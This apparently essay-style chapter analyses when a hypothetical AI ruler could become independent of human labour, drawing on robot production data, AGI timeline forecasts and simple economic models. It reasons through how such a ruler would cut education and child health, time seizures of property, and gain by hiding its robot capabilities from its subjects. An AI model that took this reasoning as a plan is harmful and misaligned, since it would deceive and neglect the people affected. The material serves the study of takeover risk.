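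Machines may replace human workers much later in some countries than in others. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could take over a significant part of the work in 18,797 kinds of task under local conditions in 124 countries. The share of tasks judged automatable ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. Physical machinery, rather than software, was the main way to automate only about 5 percent of these tasks in low-income countries and about 25 percent in high-income ones. These figures are a model's opinions about what is feasible, although they are consistent with where factories use robots. A mine in a poor country may therefore need people long after a factory in China does not, unless the AI ruler brings in the machinery, power and connections that the mine lacks.

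### Robots at work today

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025. Many of these robots are stationary arms that repeat a programmed movement. Even in factories, people far outnumber robots. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) gives 267 robots per 10,000 employees in Western Europe in 2024, or one for every 37 people. North America had one for every 49 and Asia one for every 76. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24 percent. The largest group was machines for transport and logistics.

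Humanoid robots might be able to do work that arms bolted to the floor can't, such as climbing pylons. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. They don't trust that growth rate, because production started from almost nothing and most of these robots can't yet do much useful work. Buyers mainly want them for research or publicity.

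To replace a repair crew, a robot would have to work in unfamiliar places. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested a wheeled robot with two arms in homes outside its training data. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms but often made mistakes. Robots have surely improved in the eighteen months since, but a demonstration in a kitchen is little evidence of how often a robot would succeed in a crawl space, or how many weeks it would run before a motor wore out.

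### From five million robots to a workforce

About 3.6 billion people worldwide have work. To match them one for one, the stock of 5 million industrial robots would have to increase 720-fold, or double about nine and a half times. At the 2025 growth rate of 9 percent, the stock doubles every eight years and would match the number of workers a little after 2100. The table shows what happens if it doubles much faster, counting from the end of 2025.

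| Starting stock | Target | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million industrial robots | 3.6 billion | 9.5 | Mid-2035 | End of 2044 |
| 20,000 humanoids | 3.6 billion | 17.5 | Mid-2043 | Late 2060 |
| 20,000 humanoids | 30 million | 10.6 | Mid-2036 | Early 2047 |

The 20,000 is a rough figure for all humanoids in existence, based on the production estimates above. Starting from humanoids instead of arms adds eight doublings, so the total depends heavily on whether today's arms count as early versions of a general workforce. Other assumptions matter less. For example, a robot that worked day and night might replace three people, which would remove about one and a half doublings.

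These are calculations, not forecasts, because nothing like this growth has begun. To double the stock of robots in one year, factories would have to build 5 million, about eight times as many as they built in 2025. If half of all robots also wore out each year, factories would have to build three new ones for every two in use to double the stock.

The last row may be the most relevant to an AI ruler, which would have to replace only the people it depends on, not every worker. Thirty million is one reading of Cotra's "tens of millions". Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They think factories could then be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, if everything from new plants to parts arrived on schedule. At that rate, making 30 million would take another three to six years.

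In Denain and Rivière's analysis, parts are the main constraint on building humanoids. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. The world's current output of the scarcest kinds would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think that intense demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West.

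They also looked at how quickly production of complicated goods, such as American aircraft and tanks in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine, grew in past emergencies. At similar growth rates, the output of established types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months. Human managers and workers have therefore roughly doubled output every year under pressure, but only for a few years at a time. The first row of the table requires more than nine years of yearly doubling.

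### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could sustain this kind of growth. In their first stage, AI directs human workers, for example through headsets, and physical output rises perhaps tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. They think such a system could double about once a year with roughly today's physical technology. In the third stage, machines on the scale of living cells copy themselves in days or weeks.

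An AI ruler's stake in people would grow during the first stage. If workers under its direction produced ten times as much, a 50% tax would raise ten times the revenue, and people might be worth more to a ruler than ever before. The second stage would then remove that stake within a few years. People who judged their safety by the value of their work would therefore feel safest just before they were no longer needed.

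The yearly doubling in the second stage assumes that AI can already do all mental work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* extends this to physical work, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This is reasonable for controlling the robot, since people already operate machines remotely, but it doesn't provide the robot with sensitive fingers or joints that last for years.

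Some readers thought Davidson and Hadshar were too cautious. David Manheim objected that their first stage assumes workers' productivity follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times as productive as the average, bringing everyone up to their level would raise output by much more. Another reader asked why how fast living things reproduce should limit machines, since evolution need not have produced the fastest possible design.

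The more serious doubt is about the second stage, because a factory system can copy itself only as fast as its slowest part allows. Judging by reducers, one bottleneck can give way fairly quickly, but a robot economy has thousands of them. Denain and Rivière avoid this problem by assuming that human engineers and workers run everything, so their estimates leave out both how much robots could help build robots and the trouble robots would have without people.

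### When AI could do without people

In a newsletter, Cotra distinguishes three milestones for any industry. The first is adequacy, when machines could produce at least some output without people. The second is parity, when losing the machines' work would do more damage than losing the people's. The third is supremacy, when output would rise if the people left, because their work would no longer justify the trouble of dealing with them or the food they ate.

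AI can reach parity with people without being independent of them, because both can be essential. If removing all AI would cut output by 95 percent and removing all people would cut it by 90 percent, AI has passed parity, but its independence is only 0.1.

The forecasts below use several of these definitions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455*. Cotra's dates for parity come from Greenblatt's post, which uses her terms.

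| Forecaster | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clark | AI could build its own successor with no human involvement | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Firing every researcher at the leading AI company would slow it by only about 5% | About 26% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Parity in AI research | Median early 2031 |
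| Cotra | Parity in producing and running AI | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Parity in producing AI and also in winning wars | Median late 2034 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficiency | Possibly within 5 years, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficiency | Less than 10% likely within 20 years, median 50 years, perhaps never |

Clark and Greenblatt differ partly because Clark asks whether a system could plausibly build its successor, while Greenblatt asks whether losing its researchers would make little difference to a leading company. In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate from around 15 percent to around 30 percent after AI agents did better than he expected on large programming projects. The strongest reason to doubt the early dates is that AI was still poor at judgment in his own tests, and he thinks its judgment improves much more slowly than its ability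 to carry out tasks.

Cotra expects automated research to lead fairly directly to automated industry. She expects the resulting AI to need far less data to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and run a chip factory. People or AIs would then have to build enough robots and put the AI to work everywhere. She assumes that companies throughout the supply chain will automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She also thinks a very capable AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

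Lee thinks that machines in the physical world always take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he watched small robots deliver lunch at a university and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but they still aren't. Self-driving cars could handle 99 percent of cases a decade ago, and the remaining 1 percent took years. He expects businesses to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap specialized machines and hire someone for the rest, because one worker costs less than a robot that can do everything. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid as capable as a person to hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired copies.

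Cotra and Lee disagree most about whether software or hardware limits robots more. Cotra leans towards software. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful very quickly, and the main limit would then be how many there are. Lee thinks no robot hand comes close to a human one, which can feel exactly how hard to grip, heals when cut and lasts for decades. If he is right, even a very capable AI would still have to invent and manufacture better robot bodies.

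Much of Lee's evidence is about profit, and an AI ruler might not need to make one. Delivery robots spread slowly partly because margins were low. A ruler that wanted to stop depending on people could pay for robots that lost money, just as governments at war paid for tanks. So Lee's examples are a better guide to how independent AI would be when it took power than to how quickly it could become independent afterwards. Cotra's forecast has the opposite weakness, because it depends on companies wanting to automate every step, even those where workers are cheap.

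The sources therefore support a range for self-sufficiency from the early 2030s to the 2070s or later, but offer little support for any particular date within it. Cotra and Greenblatt give similar dates, but this adds less confidence than two independent estimates would, because they use the same definitions and compare their forecasts with each other's. Greenblatt describes his numbers as unstable, and they mostly leave out the possibility that governments act forcefully to slow AI.

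### Needing some people

Long before it became self-sufficient, an AI ruler might need only a small part of humanity. If it needed thirty million workers, that would be less than 0.4 percent of eight billion people. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and families. If each depended on ten other people, the total would be 330 million, or about 4 percent. The ruler's need for human work would give it no reason to protect the rest.

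Cotra thinks that whether AI could take over depends heavily on exactly how many people it would need. An AI that needed a million people would have to keep a whole society working, but one that needed a thousand could force them to help or find volunteers.

Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall so low while any human work remained, because the work is scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of its tasks, somebody has to be at that mine. People also climb telephone poles to replace cables, and crawl under buildings to connect them. He thinks millions of people might be needed, or even hundreds of millions. That would make it harder for a ruler to gather the people it needs in one place and neglect everywhere else.

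But scattered workers need not be specialists. Lee agrees that, perhaps a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could run a society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces. Because the AI would supply the knowledge, nearly any healthy adult could replace a worker, which would leave each worker with little bargaining power.

People have some protection as long as nobody has the map that Cotra wants. A ruler that doesn't know which people its power stations depend on risks a blackout whenever it abandons a town, so it has reason to be careful with everyone, including people it turns out not to need. This protection would weaken as the AI studied its own supply chain, which it would have strong reason to do. It could learn a lot by watching what stopped working during a strike or an epidemic.

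### Planning for independence

An AI ruler that expects to stop needing people would value them less even while it still needed them. Suppose it has a patience of 0.95 and can build a school for 100. From the fifth year on, the better-educated workers pay 10 more in tax every year. If the ruler expects to need workers forever, the extra tax is worth about 155 to it now, so it builds the school.

Suppose there is some chance each year that machines make the workers unnecessary, after which the school brings in nothing. Lee's median of fifty years corresponds to a constant chance of about 1.4 percent a year. The school is then worth about 114, and the ruler still builds it. Even odds that machines replace the workers within ten years, slightly lower than Cotra's estimate, correspond to about 7 percent a year. The school is then worth only 48, so the ruler doesn't build it, although it will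 probably need human workers for years. The ruler would first cut the spending that takes longest to pay off, such as education and the health of young children, but would keep feeding the engineers at its power stations until machines could replace them.

A ruler that expects to stop depending on human work may still gain by waiting to seize people's property, if it is patient and the property will still be there. In the example based on Thompson's model, the ruler can tax people 40 a year or seize 100 at once and get only 10 a year afterward. If it taxes for one more year before seizing, it gives up 60 this year and gains 90 the next.

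However, the property may not be there to take if people can see what is coming. Suppose everyone knows the robots will be ready in 2036. Nobody will build a workshop in 2035 for the ruler to take a year later. The ruler then gains less by waiting and may do better to seize everything in 2035, and people who foresee that will stop building in 2034. Expecting the ruler to stop needing human work could thus damage production many years before the robots exist. Uncertainty about the date would soften the effect, since people who think they may have another decade will still plant and build. An AI ruler would therefore collect more for longer if it kept its subjects from knowing how many robots it had and what they could do.
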